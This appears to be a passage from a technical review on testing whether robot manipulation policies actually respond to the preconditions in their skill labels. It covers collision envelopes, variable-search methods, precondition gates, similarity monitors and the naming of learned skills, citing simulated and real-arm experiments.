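With the first two resets, the arm hit the drawer in all 10 trials, so posture alone can't explain the failure. The policy failed even when the drawer was invisible, so the sight of the drawer can't explain it either, and the solid drawer was enough to stop the push.

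These trials don't show whether the sight of an open drawer would cause a failure by itself. Closing the drawer removes the obstacle but also changes the image, and erasing the drawer from the image couldn't have helped while the arm was still hitting it. A fourth reset that showed the open drawer in the image but let the arm pass through it would settle this. Over all 640 handoffs, erasing the leftover objects from the image raised the success rate by only 1.7 percentage points (95 percent interval −0.5 to 3.9), so the sight of them probably matters little for this policy.

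The arm's starting posture mattered most overall. Returning the arm to its home position raised success from 14.2 to 82.8 percent, so nearly every skill in the set has the unstated condition that the arm starts near its usual position.

The middle drawer must be closed for the plate skill to succeed, but the policy doesn't respond to this condition. The arm starts moving whether the drawer is open or closed, so changing the label to "push the plate when the middle drawer is closed" might lead a reader to expect the robot to wait if the drawer is open.

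### Measuring the space a skill needs

The same open drawer affected other skills differently. Nine skills could follow "open the middle drawer", and with the drawer closed, each succeeded in at least 9 of 10 runs. With it open, the arm hit the drawer in six of the skills, and five of those succeeded in at most 4 of 10 runs. In the other three skills, such as turning on the stove, the arm stayed clear of the drawer and at least 9 of 10 runs succeeded. Whether a skill needs the drawer closed therefore depends on where it moves the arm.

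Zhang and colleagues measured this by running each skill alone in its usual scene and keeping the successful runs, between 37 and 89 per skill. They divided the space around the robot into cubes with 1 cm sides and recorded which cubes the arm, the gripper and any held object passed through. The skill's envelope gives, for each cube x, the share of the N successful runs that passed through it:

E(x) = (number of runs that passed through x) / N.

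If a leftover object occupies the set of cubes V, two numbers describe how far it gets in the way:

m = max E(x) and o = Σ E(x), each over all x in V.

Here m is the highest share of successful runs that passed through any one cube, and o is the expected overlap in cubic centimetres. Suppose the coffee robot's elbow swings through the space that an open cupboard door would occupy. If 40 of 50 successful pours passed through one of the door's cubes, and no other cube has a higher share, m is 0.8. If half the runs passed through each of 200 cubes and none passed through the rest, o is 100 cm³. Zhang and colleagues count a skill as blocked when m is at least 0.05, so three runs out of 50 passing through the same cube are enough.

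The overlap predicted collisions with an AUROC of 0.946. This is the probability that a randomly chosen handoff with a collision scores higher than one without, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.986 for drawers and 0.847 for loose objects. The calculation uses only the paths the arm takes when nothing is in the way, not failed runs. If the policy steered around obstacles, these paths wouldn't predict collisions nearly as well, so this is further evidence that the policy ignores the drawer.

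A description of the scene isn't a good substitute for these measurements. The researchers asked three vision-language models, using images or text, whether the next skill would succeed. The best reached an AUROC of 0.793, against 0.902 for a small model based on the envelopes. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers had fitted the small model to earlier successes and failures. But an open drawer looks like a problem to anyone who doesn't know the arm's path, and the best vision-language model mistakenly flagged nearly every skill after one was left open as blocked, including turning on the stove.

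Finally, the researchers used the envelopes to decide when a short program should close a drawer before the next skill began. Success over all 640 handoffs rose to 92.3 percent, about the same as when the simulator restored the scene. This confirms the condition through an action a robot could take. But all the results come from one policy in one simulated kitchen, and the method would work less well for a policy whose path varies with the scene.

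### When the policy sees something unfamiliar

Other policies may be more sensitive to what they see. *BOSS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies changes that affect neither the preconditions nor the effects of the planner's operator. In one example, a robot has learned to move an empty bowl to a cabinet. If an earlier skill puts a potato in the bowl, the planner still permits the move, but the image no longer matches the training data.

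In their simplest challenge, they compared 44 simulated tasks with versions that each contained one such change. They tested three behavioural cloning networks and the vision-language-action model OpenVLA, and measured the relative drop in success, so a fall from 80 to 40 percent counts as a drop of 50 percent. The last two columns of the table show average success on the changed tasks before and after they added more varied training data.

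| Method | Tasks that got worse (%) | Average drop in those tasks (%) | Success, original training (%) | Success, varied training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-ResNet-RNN | 68 | 67 | 25 | 31 |
| BC-ResNet-T | 66 | 35 | 67 | 54 |
| BC-ViT-T | 50 | 34 | 74 | 64 |
| OpenVLA | 66 | 54 | 54 | 54 |

The average drops of 67, 35, 34 and 54 percent exclude every task that stayed the same or improved. Including those tasks would make OpenVLA's average drop at most about 36 percent. Averaging only the tasks that got worse also makes some chance variation look like an effect, since about half the tasks would get slightly worse by luck even if the change did nothing. But when Yang and colleagues made two or three changes per task, more tasks were affected and the drops were larger.

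They attribute the drops to the altered image. If they are right, the policy responds to whether the bowl is empty, although neither the planner nor the task requires it to be. But an added object or an open drawer can also physically obstruct the arm, and Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier work for not separating visual and physical causes.

Yang and colleagues collected extra training data by replaying recorded movements in the changed scenes and keeping the replays that succeeded. Such replays could also help explain why the policy fails in a scene. A replay moves the arm without using the camera, so if it succeeds where the policy fails, an obstacle on the recorded path can't explain the failure. If the replay also fails, the scene has probably changed in a way that requires a different movement.

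The replays produced 57,000 demonstrations, nearly 30 times the original number. Only one of the four methods improved on the changed tasks, and two got worse. An unwanted condition can therefore persist even when the training data include many scenes that violate it.

### Conditions that work together

Testing one change at a time can underestimate how much several conditions matter together. In *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026) chose ten three-skill sequences from the BOSS tasks that the robot rarely completed, even though the individual skills succeeded 79 percent of the time on average when tested alone. When a skill stalled, they restored parts of the scene in the simulator and let the robot continue.

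| What they restored | All three skills completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8 |
| Arm | 13.2 |
| Arm and drawers | 21.2 |
| Arm and other displaced objects | 26.8 |
| Everything | 51.8 |

Restoring the drawers along with the arm added 8.0 points over restoring the arm alone, and restoring the other objects along with the arm added 13.6. If these effects were additive, restoring everything would give 34.8 percent. The actual figure is 17 points higher, because a robot can't finish if removing one obstacle leaves another in place. An experimenter who restored only the drawers might conclude that they hardly matter.

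The small effect of the arm doesn't contradict the results of Zhang and colleagues. In these sequences, the simulator already returned the arm to its home position between skills, which removed most of the posture problem before the test began.

Wagh and colleagues also checked whether the failures were due to bad luck. At least one of eight attempts succeeded from a clean starting scene, but all eight failed from the scenes that earlier skills had left behind. A robot that shows this pattern is probably missing a condition.

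Restoring the usual scene can also do harm. The researchers trained a policy to return displaced drawers to their original position. This helped when an open drawer blocked a skill that didn't involve the drawer, raising one sequence's success rate from 0 to 27 percent. But when the skill was meant to operate the drawer, the policy undid the skill's work, and another sequence's success rate fell from 32 to 21 percent. Keeping the drawers closed would therefore be a poor rule for the whole kitchen.

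### Searching for relevant variables in simulation

The drawer was easy to suspect because the arm visibly hit it. When nobody has a suspect, an experimenter needs a systematic search. Lee, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reasoning in Simulation for Structure and Transfer Learning of Robot Manipulation*, search a fast, approximate simulator with a method called CREST. It works as follows:

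1. Choose a random scene and find a movement that solves the task in that scene.
2. Change a single variable, such as the colour of one block, and repeat exactly the same movement.
3. If the movement now fails, count the variable as relevant. If it still succeeds, leave the variable out.
4. For each relevant variable, find the smallest set of movement settings that has to change to solve the task again.

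For the coffee robot, the method would first find a movement that fills a cup at one position. The same movement would fill a cup of another colour but miss a cup 10 cm to the left, so colour would be irrelevant and position would be relevant.

In a block-stacking task, scenes with 18 blocks had 126 variables. The search selected 5: two position coordinates for each of the two blocks involved, and the height of the lower block. For opening a crate, it selected 6 of 80 variables. The researchers then built policies that received only the selected variables.

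They trained ten policies of each type on half the range of block colours and tested them on the other half. Without further training, none of the policies that received every variable reached the required performance on the new colours, compared with six of the ten with reduced inputs and nine of the ten in which each movement setting received only its own relevant variables. On familiar colours, four, seven and ten policies reached it, respectively. The full policies had evidently learned to use colour, which is irrelevant to stacking, so a label for one of them would have needed a condition about colour. The reduced policies can't depend on colour.

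CREST finds what a movement must take into account to succeed, which is related to the success meaning of "precondition" but isn't the same. The cup's position is relevant because the arm has to move differently for each position, but no particular position is required. The search also assumes that the skill's preconditions are already known. For stacking, these are that the robot holds the block and that nothing obstructs its path, so the method as Lee and colleagues describe it would assume that the drawer is closed. They leave learning the preconditions to future work.

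Like the input selection of de Haan and colleagues, the search also doesn't show which of its remaining inputs a trained policy responds to.

Changing one variable at a time can also miss a condition that has a backup. If two lamps light the counter and either gives enough light, switching off one makes no difference, so the search would drop both. Noise causes the opposite error. In an artificial test with a known answer, CREST found every relevant variable but also included some irrelevant ones once the researchers added noise to the actions.

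### Striking out candidate conditions

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that explains why a user's proposed action failed by looking for a missing precondition, expressed in words people already use. People first supply a list of concepts, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", and the researchers train a classifier to detect each one.

The search starts with every concept absent from the failed state as a candidate, because the missing precondition must be among them. It then samples other states by random walks from states near the failure. Whenever the action works in a state, the search removes every candidate absent there, since the action evidently doesn't need it. If H is the set of candidates and C(s) is the set of concepts present in state s, each success in s replaces H with H ∩ C(s).

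In the game Montezuma's Revenge, moving left fails when a skull is in the way, and the search returns "no skull on the left". The search found the right concept in all four failures tested in this game, and in a version of the puzzle game Sokoban where a switch must be on before the player can push a box.

If no candidates remain, the list is missing either a concept or a combination of concepts. Noticing this can keep a person who chooses from a fixed list from settling for the nearest wrong answer. Policy D from the worked example shows how a combination can be missing. It pours if either the cup or the tray is there. Starting from a scene with neither, adding only the cup makes it pour, which rules out "tray", and adding only the tray makes it pour, which rules out "cup". The list included both words but not the combination "cup or tray".

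The method also estimates how confident to be in the surviving candidate. In a simplified version with perfect classifiers, suppose a concept is present in a share q of all states, and the search has seen n states where the action works, all of which contain the concept. An irrelevant concept would survive this by chance with probability qⁿ. If it was equally likely at the start that the concept was a precondition or not, the probability that it is one is now

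1 / (1 + qⁿ).

Ten successes raise the probability to 99.9 percent for a concept present in half of all states, but only to 74 percent for one present in 90 percent of states. In the experiments, the lowest confidence was 51 percent, for a very common concept. If the tray is present in every sampled state, q is 1 and the probability stays at 50 percent however many states the search examines. Silver and colleagues' procedure had the same problem with statements that were always true in the demonstrations.

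Sreedharan and colleagues recover the conditions under which an action can be carried out, as defined by the game's rules and by what the researchers counted as failure. An agent playing the game might never respond to one of those conditions, such as the skull. To find conditions the policy does respond to, an experimenter could use the same procedure but test whether the policy begins the action in a scene, instead of whether the action works there. For policy C, the search would start with a cup on the bare counter, where the arm stays still. It would list the conditions missing from that scene and strike out any that are also missing from scenes where the arm pours. "Tray in place" would stay on the list. The experimenter should then confirm it with matched pairs, because staying on the list is weaker evidence than changing the tray and watching the pouring stop.

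### Rewriting the label

A rewritten label should state the two kinds of condition separately. The label for a coffee robot that behaves like policy C and also hits an open cupboard door might be "Pours when a cup is under the spout and the tray is in place. Works only if the cupboard door is closed, but moves even if it is open." The first sentence describes what the policy responds to, and the second is there to warn the user about a condition the policy ignores.

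The precondition also has to be worded strictly enough. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, give the example of a simulated robot that moves to a can it has to pick up and stops where the can is visible but too far away to grasp. When the researchers required the object to be within arm's reach, instead of just in the same area, their system detected 12 more cases in which the robot wasn't ready for the next skill and made 25 more attempts to move closer. They report that the stricter requirement also recovered one task, turning on a radio.

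Most of the remaining failures had other causes, and the counts come from a single round of ten runs. They show only that vague wording had hidden some failures. Rui and colleagues suggest deriving the condition from the skill that comes next. "Near the can" could then mean within reach if the robot is about to grasp the can, but something looser if it is about to take a photograph.

Some conditions are hard to describe briefly. In *Relational Learning for Skill Preconditions*, Sharma and Kroemer (2020) trained models to predict from a scene whether a skill can be carried out, so "precondition" again has the success meaning. One version described each pair of objects with a fixed set of spatial relations, similar to "above" or "left of". Another used 256 unnamed numbers per pair, which a network had learned from simulated interactions. The table shows weighted F1 scores, which account for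 both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1.

| Skill and test scenes | Fixed relations | Learned numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping six objects in a line | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| The same, with objects of new sizes and shapes | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Cutting food with four other objects present | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Removing a block from a stack of seven | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The readable version lost nothing for simple sweeping. For the stack, words like "above" weren't enough, because two stacks can fit the same description even if only one stays up. The envelopes of Zhang and colleagues offer a compromise. Each envelope is a grid of cubes that nobody can read, but the system can name the object that overlaps with it, such as the middle drawer.

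Readable conditions are worth some loss of accuracy if people have to act on them. Sreedharan and colleagues had 48 students play the Sokoban game with the switch. After a mistake, one group received the missing condition in words, and the other saw a saliency map that highlighted the relevant area. The first group finished in 44 seconds on average, and the second in 134 seconds.

### When to stop adding conditions

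No label can list everything that might prevent a pour. AI researchers call this the qualification problem. Sreedharan and colleagues report only one missing condition, because people prefer short explanations. One condition is enough to explain a single failure, but a label also has to let people predict what the policy will do in untested scenes.

A label should include a condition only if it makes predictions of the robot's behaviour noticeably more accurate. Suppose the experimenter records what the coffee robot does in 200 new scenes. "Pours when a cup is under the spout" predicts its behaviour correctly in 150. Adding "and the tray is in place" raises this to 184, and then adding "and the lamp is on" raises it to 185. The label should include the tray but not the lamp, which improves the prediction in only one more scene.

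The new scenes also guard against false discoveries. If an experimenter tests 20 irrelevant features with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, about one will seem to matter by chance. The scenes should resemble those in which the robot will work, but vary enough to separate the effect of the cup from that of the tray. If the kitchen is always lit, the label can leave out the lamp, and the experimenter can state that all the tests took place in good light.

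Several conditions can sometimes merge into one. "Middle drawer closed, top drawer closed and no bottle beside the stove" might become "nothing in the arm's path". The merged condition is shorter, but a user can't check it without knowing where the arm will go.

If the label still needs half a dozen conditions, it may be better to change the policy. A developer could remove an irrelevant input, as Lee and colleagues did with colour, or add demonstrations of pouring into a cup on the bare counter. Yang and colleagues found that more varied data don't always remove an unwanted condition, so the experimenter would have to test the label again on the new policy.

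## When a separate component checks the precondition

If a gate, such as a planner or classifier, checks for a cup before the pouring policy starts, the label can be accurate for the whole robot even if the policy itself would pour without a cup. An experimenter has to test the gate and the policy separately to find out which part of the robot the label describes.

### What the policy has to do

Silver and colleagues spell out the contract between the parts of a skill. The operator has preconditions P, add effects E⁺ and delete effects E⁻, and a sampler proposes a target state x′, for instance one in which the cup is full, for the policy to reach from the current state x. If abstract(x) is the set of the planner's statements that are true in x, the contract is:

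if P ⊆ abstract(x), then abstract(x′) = (abstract(x) \ E⁻) ∪ E⁺, and the policy's actions lead from x to x′.

The contract constrains the policy only when the preconditions hold. If no cup is under the spout, a policy that pours onto the counter fulfils the contract just as well as one that keeps the pot level.

*PDSketch* (2023), which describes a language for defining and learning planning operators, distinguishes preconditions from conditional effects. A precondition determines when a controller may run but doesn't specify what happens if it runs anyway. A controller with a conditional effect may run in any state, but the effect occurs only if the condition holds. For example, a programmer could specify that the robot may tilt a pot only over a cup, or that it may always tilt the pot and will fill a cup if one is there. Neither description implies that the policy responds to the cup.

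The system of Silver and colleagues checks preconditions before the robot moves. The planner simulates each policy with a known model of the environment, tries other targets if the policy doesn't reach the first, and returns a list of actions. Checking only in advance is safe in their environments, which are deterministic and fully observed. In a kitchen, someone could take the cup away after the planning, and a robot that just played back the list would pour anyway.

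### Gates that use a camera

In *Reactive Long Horizon Task Execution via Visual Skill and Precondition Models*, Mukherjee, Paxton and colleagues (2020) built gates that check preconditions while a robot arm stacks coloured blocks. Each skill has preconditions, expected effects, a policy and a termination model, which estimates whether the skill is finished. The preconditions are predicates, such as whether a block is in the gripper or has another block on top of it.

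The researchers wrote some predicates by hand and trained networks to recognise three others. Each network receives the robot's joint angles and a three-dimensional scan of the scene with the relevant blocks marked, and outputs the probability that the predicate is true. The training scans came from a simulator, which also supplied the correct answers.

Before running each skill, the system checks that skill's preconditions. If one is false, it works backwards through the plan until it finds a skill whose preconditions hold, and runs that skill. If it finds none, or has retried a skill too often, it makes a new plan. The table shows how often the robot built the right stack.

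| Version | Stacking, simulated (250 trials) | Reordering a stack, simulated (250 trials) | Stacking, real arm (10 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries or new plans | 91.6% | 84.0% | 1 of 10 |
| Retries only | 95.6% | 89.2% | 6 of 10 |
| Retries and new plans | 98.0% | 96.0% | 8 of 10 |

The gains come from checking and recovering, not from better policies. When the full system puts a fallen block back, the predicate models have detected the fall and the planner has chosen another skill, although someone watching might think the stacking policy had responded. The procedure doesn't recheck the preconditions while a skill is running, so if a block falls then, the immediate response depends on the policy and the termination model.

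One network can also serve as the gate for many skills. *ConditionNET* (2025) presents a classifier that takes an image and a description of an action and predicts whether the image shows the action's precondition, its effect or neither.

*Code Models are Zero-shot Precondition Reasoners* (2023) reports adding a precondition check to a language agent for ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The share of actions compatible with the true preconditions rose from 81 to 96 percent, but the success rate rose only from 44 to 48 percent. The check can prevent an impossible action without making the agent choose a useful one.

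### Testing the gate and the policy separately

**The gate can be tested on states in which the condition is false.** The tester gives the gate images with no cup under the spout and records how often it would let the skill start. No arm has to move, so the tester can use thousands of images. As with a probe, the images should include all four combinations of cup and tray. The tester should report false refusals as well as false acceptances.

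The tester bypasses the gate, either by forcing its output to "yes" or by calling the policy directly, and starts the policy in the same scenes. Each run without a cup needs a matched run with one.

Running the policy on its own can be awkward if it needs information that only the rest of the system provides. The policies of Silver and colleagues take numerical features of specific objects as input, so deleting the cup would leave its features without values. The tester can move the cup to the far end of the counter instead. The policy also needs a target state, which should be the same in both runs so that a change in the target can't explain a change in behaviour. Because the target describes a full cup in a particular place, the tester should also vary the target separately to see whether the policy simply follows it.

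The tester can make the condition false after the skill has begun by taking the cup away at several points with all the components running, such as while the arm is carrying the pot and just after it begins to tilt. If the arm stops, the tester has to record which component stopped it, which could be the policy, the termination model or a gate that rechecks the condition. Repeating the run without the gate helps to identify which one it was.

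The table shows what the main combinations mean for the label "pours only when a cup is under the spout", assuming that when a cup is there, the gate opens and the policy pours.

| Gate alone, no cup | Policy alone, no cup | Whole robot, cup removed during the run | What follows for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Doesn't pour | Stops | True of the robot and of the network |
| Refuses | Pours | Stops | True of the robot but false of the network, so another component must be stopping the pour |
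| Refuses | Pours | Pours | True only of the moment when the skill starts |
| Refuses | Doesn't pour | Pours | The policy needs a cup to begin but not to continue |
| Accepts | Doesn't pour | Stops | True of the network, while the gate adds no protection |
| Accepts | Pours | Pours | False of the robot and of the network |

If the policy doesn't pour in the bypass test, the unfamiliar scene may be the only reason, so the test needs the same controls as any other removal test, such as the red cup.

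### The same policies with and without a gate

An experiment by Jang and colleagues comes close to a bypass test, although their gate checks for a meaningful instruction instead of an object. They ran six policies in simulated kitchen scenes, first without the gate and then with it. At the start of a run, the gate requests two action sequences for the same image and random noise, one with the given instruction and one with an empty instruction. If the sequences differ by no more than random noise usually causes, the gate holds the arm still for the whole run.

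The table shows how often the arm held still when the instruction was empty, "do something", or "xxx", and how often the policy completed the task when the instruction was valid.

| Policy | Held still, no gate (%) | Held still, with gate (%) | Valid task completed, no gate (%) | Valid task completed, with gate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by the researchers | 0 | 98.5–100 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
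| GR00T N1.7, official version | 0 | 99–100 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| π₀.₅ | 0 | 66–100 | 96.0 | 73.5 |
| SmolVLA | 0 | 100 | 75.5 | 67.5 |
| Fast-WAM | 0 | 96–100 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Evo-1 | 0 | 100 | 92.0 | 87.5 |

Without the gate, every policy started moving in every run. With an empty instruction, five of the six policies completed an unrequested task in 30.5 to 94 percent of runs. A label such as "acts only when given a task" would therefore be nearly true of five of the robots with their gates, at least for these inputs, but false of all six policies without them.

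The gate's perfect results for empty instructions were expected, because it then compares two identical inputs. The other two instructions are a better test, and the gate failed on them for π₀.₅. It let 34 percent of the "xxx" runs through, and the policy completed a task in most of them. It also blocked 22 percent of the valid instructions, mainly for three tasks. One of these was the task π₀.₅ most often performs without an instruction, so the instruction barely changes the action and the gate has little to detect. Jang and colleagues conclude that developers have to validate the gate for each policy.

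A simpler gate that blocks the robot only when there is no command would still let impossible commands through. When Jang and colleagues told the two GR00T policies to do impossible things, such as "eat the cream cheese", both started acting in every run. One completed some other task in 61 percent of runs, and the other did so in 73 percent.

Adding the condition to the instruction in words ("if no task is given do not move") stopped none of the six policies, and SmolVLA's success rate with valid instructions fell from 75.5 to 1 percent.

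### Testing skills only where they should work

Many evaluations start a skill only in states where its precondition holds. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) do this on a large scale in *Behavior-Skill*. They divided 10,000 demonstrations of 50 simulated household tasks into 235,492 skill instances. To test a skill, they restore the simulator to the moment just before a demonstrator began the skill, give the policy an instruction and check whether the policy reaches the skill's goal within twice the time the demonstrator took.

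Starting each skill from a restored state prevents an early mistake from hiding what a robot can do later in a task. For example, π₀.₅ scored zero on washing a baseball cap when it had to do the whole task in order, but completed 80 percent of the task's skills when it started each one from a restored state. Across all 50 tasks, π₀.₅ completed an average of 48.4 percent of the skills and GR00T N1.7 completed 42.5 percent. Pouring was among the least successful types of skill.

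These figures measure how well a policy performs when the condition holds, not whether it depends on the condition. Policies A and B from the worked example pour 96 and 95 times out of 100 when both cup and tray are in place, so they would score almost equally on this kind of test, even though only A responds to the cup. Low scores don't show whether a policy depends on the condition either, because it may respond to the cup and still miss it. In a separate test on 12 tasks, π₀.₅ succeeded at "open door" in 9 percent of attempts when making popcorn and 78 percent when cooking hot dogs. Ma and colleagues attribute such differences to the objects and their surroundings.

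The restored states also contain whatever else was there when the demonstrator began, including any tray. To turn the benchmark into a test of dependence, a researcher could restore the same state, move the cup out from under the spout and run the policy again. The researcher would also have to measure whether the policy tilts the pot instead of whether it reaches the goal.

Ma and colleagues also trained versions of the policies that received only the instruction for the whole task, such as making popcorn. With this instruction alone, π₀.₅ completed 42.4 percent of the skills and GR00T N1.7 completed 36.9 percent, only about 6 points less than the versions told which skill to perform. The policies therefore seem to get much of their information about what to do next from the scene, as they did in the instruction tests.

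### When one skill has to prepare for the next

A robot that runs skills in sequence starts each one wherever the previous one ended. Rui and colleagues studied these handoffs with π₀.₅ in the same family of household tasks. Their system gives each skill a contract that lists its name, objects, instruction, time limit, how often to check progress, and a postcondition that should hold at the end. The contract has no separate precondition for the next skill.

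A vision-language model checks the postcondition every 200 simulation steps, using images from the robot's head and both wrists. If the condition holds, the robot moves on to the next skill. The postcondition for navigation includes the stricter requirement that an object be within arm's reach, so that finishing navigation leaves the robot ready for the next skill.

Most skills did well from restored states. The robot succeeded in 28 of 29 attempts to pick something up, 11 of 13 to place an object in a container, and 27 of 35 to move to a target. In 30 runs where it had to combine the skills, it completed an average of only 19.5 percent of the planned steps. In one round of ten runs, Rui and colleagues attributed 130 failed attempts to three causes.

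| Cause | Failed attempts | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 58 | The robot reaches the object but doesn't grasp, operate or place it correctly |
| Finding the target | 37 | The object is out of view, or the robot chooses the wrong one |
| Readiness for the next skill | 35 | The robot stops too far away to use its arm |

The control failures show that a skill can fail even after the robot has reached the right object. They don't show that the policy ignores a precondition, because the robot may have responded to the object and then grasped it badly. The readiness failures don't show this either. When the checker classifies the robot as too far away, the robot usually moves again before trying to grasp, so the experiment can't show whether the grasping policy would have closed the gripper on air if it had started too far away.

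The attribution is provisional because it relies on the reasons the checker gave. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the checker's decisions and confirmed 20 of the 21 failures on which they reached a joint verdict, but they didn't validate the causes. That figure also doesn't measure how often the checker wrongly approved a skill, which is the more dangerous error for a gate.

Rui and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, deriving a readiness condition from the next skill. This would make the precondition explicit, so a tester could check it separately from the policy. Before placing an object in a container, for example, the robot would have to be holding the object, with the container within reach and its opening suitably placed.

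### Comparing the scene with the demonstrations

Some monitors check whether a policy is in a familiar situation rather than whether a named condition holds. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) combines three scores, which measure whether the target object is in view, how closely the policy's internal representation of the image resembles those from the demonstrations, and how well the gripper is positioned to grasp. A network estimates the lowest combined score the robot will reach if it continues. If the estimate falls below zero, the system adjusts the action in small steps.

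When the researchers moved the objects or changed the robot's starting position, the policies succeeded in 20 to 25 percent of runs without the monitor and in every run with it. These included 50 monitored runs of each of two tasks on a real arm. The improvement is large, though some of the lower rates can't be exact, since 25 percent of 50 runs isn't a whole number. It applies to objects moved by up to 5 cm or turned by up to 30 degrees. Ahmed and Begum report that the estimates become unreliable beyond that.

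A related system shows how resemblance can differ from a named condition. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, calculate familiarity as

exp(−D² / 2),

where D is the distance between the representation of the current view and those from the demonstrations, adjusted for how much the demonstrations vary. Suppose D is 1 for an empty version of the usual tray, and 3 for a cup on a striped tray that the demonstrators never used. The familiarity scores are then 0.61 and 0.01. A monitor that relied on this score could allow the robot to pour onto the empty tray but stop it from pouring into the cup. A gate that checks for the cup should do the opposite.

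The visibility score can narrow this gap if the developer chooses the cup as the target object, since a missing cup should then lower the score. But if the developer chooses the pot because the robot grasps it, the monitor could give a high visibility score with no cup in sight.

An unfamiliar scene isn't always a problem, so *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a monitor that first flags scenes that differ from the demonstrations, then filters out harmless changes. Similarity monitors can detect problems that no label mentions, such as an odd arm posture, but they don't replace a test for the cup.

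### When a reliable gate is enough

Whether the policy itself depends on the precondition doesn't matter if the gate is reliable, the robot always uses it, the cup can't disappear during the pour, and the label is a claim only about the whole robot. A person can read the gate's condition, test it without moving the robot, and replace it without retraining the policy. Mukherjee and colleagues also expected predicate models to transfer to the real world better than policies, because a yes-or-no classifier is easier to train.

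Gates make mistakes, however, and then the policy's response determines what happens. The probability that the robot starts pouring without a cup is

P(gate accepts | no cup) × P(policy pours | no cup, gate accepts).

Suppose the coffee robot receives 1,000 requests a month, 50 of them when no cup is there, and the gate wrongly accepts 4 percent of those 50, or two a month. The robot would spill coffee about 1.8 times a month with policy B, which pours onto an empty tray 91 percent of the time, and about once every eight months with policy A, which does so 6 percent of the time.

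The estimate for policy A assumes that the policy is no more likely to pour in scenes the gate wrongly accepts than in other scenes without a cup. If both networks learned from the same demonstrations or use the same camera, the estimate may be too optimistic. For example, a reflection on the tray might cause the gate to detect a cup and the policy to pour. A tester should therefore collect the scenes that the gate wrongly accepts and run the policy in those too.

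A gate that checks only at the start also can't stop the pour if the cup moves later. Rechecking helps only if it is frequent enough. At the frame rate of the demonstrations used by Rui and colleagues, 200 steps take almost 7 seconds, and in that time a robot could pour much of a cup of coffee onto the counter. To stop in time, the system needs either a gate that checks more often or a policy that responds to the cup while pouring.

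Developers may also reuse the policy without its original gate. Mukherjee and colleagues present their skills as a library that people can keep adding to, and a new planner might use looser preconditions for the pouring skill. The bypass test shows what the policy would do in that case. If the policy pours onto an empty tray, it should be documented as needing a gate, and its label shouldn't suggest that it checks for a cup.

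## Testing labels attached after training

Some networks form their own skills during training, and people name each skill afterwards based on what it typically does. An experimenter can test such a name by forcing the skill to run where its name implies it shouldn't, by using the name to predict behaviour in edited scenes, or by swapping the names of two skills. Researchers have done only some of this testing, and the fullest results are for skills written in words for language agents.

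### Names from instruction words

Garg, Vaidyanath and colleagues (2022), in *LISA*, trained two networks together on demonstrations with written instructions. A skill predictor reads the instruction and the agent's observations, and outputs a list of numbers z̃. The system replaces z̃ with the nearest of K learned entries in a codebook:

z = argmin ‖z̃ − zᵏ‖, over k = 1, …, K.

The chosen entry is the skill code. The policy receives this code and the recent observations but never the instruction. After 10 steps, the predictor chooses again. The demonstrations don't mark where one part of a task ends and the next begins, so the networks have to learn the division.

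One of the test environments is a simulated table with a drawer, a faucet and two mugs, for which the system had 20 codes. To interpret the codes, Garg and colleagues ran the trained system on a set of instructions, noted which codes it used for each instruction, and counted each word of the instruction toward each of those codes. They displayed the counts as heat maps and word clouds. Words about closing the drawer dominate the cloud for code 14, so they named that skill "closing the drawer".

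They acknowledge that these plots can be noisy, because they don't know which words belong to which code. Suppose the coffee robot uses code 3 and then code 7 when told to "fetch the tray and fill the cup". Both codes receive the words "tray", "fill" and "cup". Other instructions could show which words go with each code, but not if cups and trays always appear together.

The words also come from the instructions rather than the robot's behavior, and the procedure as described doesn't exclude failed runs. For example, Garg and colleagues match code 4 to "turn faucet left", although the whole system had a success rate of zero on that task. The code may still produce roughly the right movement, but the matched words aren't evidence that it does.

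They also estimated the mutual information between the instruction l and the code z,

I(z, l) = H(z) − H(z | l),

which measures how far the instruction narrows down the code. It rose during training, so the codes do carry information from the instructions. It doesn't measure what the policy does with a code, or in which scenes.

### Names from segments of recordings

*Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called LAST. It first gives the language model GPT-4 the goal of a recorded household task and the names of the actions, such as "PickupObject Apple", but no images. GPT-4 cuts the recording into pieces of up to five actions and describes each piece, for instance as "navigate to kitchen step 1". A second model then merges neighbouring pieces into skills, and a term in its training objective favours using few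 skills per recording.

GPT-4's descriptions help form the skills, but people choose the final names. Fu and colleagues trained the system three times with different random seeds, found five skills that appeared every time, and named them by looking at their segments. Two of them are "take from open receptacle" and "navigate in kitchen / bedroom". As evidence for the names, the researchers show how often each action occurs in a skill's segments. Picking up is frequent in the first skill, and moving ahead makes up more than 70 percent of the second.

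These shares support the verbs "take" and "navigate", but not the conditions "open" and "kitchen / bedroom". An agent crossing a bathroom would also mostly move ahead. Testing whether the taking skill depends on an open receptacle would require running it in front of a closed microwave and checking whether the agent still reaches for the food.

Zhang, Wu and Han (2026), in *Decompose and Recompose*, use a vision-language model to label segments of robot-arm recordings. They cut the recordings wherever the gripper opens or closes, the arm stops, or the recording ends. The model receives the images from the start and end of each segment, the task instruction and the names of the objects, and writes a label such as Grasp[knife]. A rule sets the verb to "Grasp" if the gripper closes during the segment and to "Release" if it opens. The same procedure could also label a network's own skills, although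 the segments here come from cutting rules.

The rule guarantees that the verb matches the gripper's state, but the gripper may be empty. A planner that uses the same vocabulary represents switching on a lamp as Reach[button], Grasp[button] and Push[button], although a robot doesn't need to grasp a button to push it.

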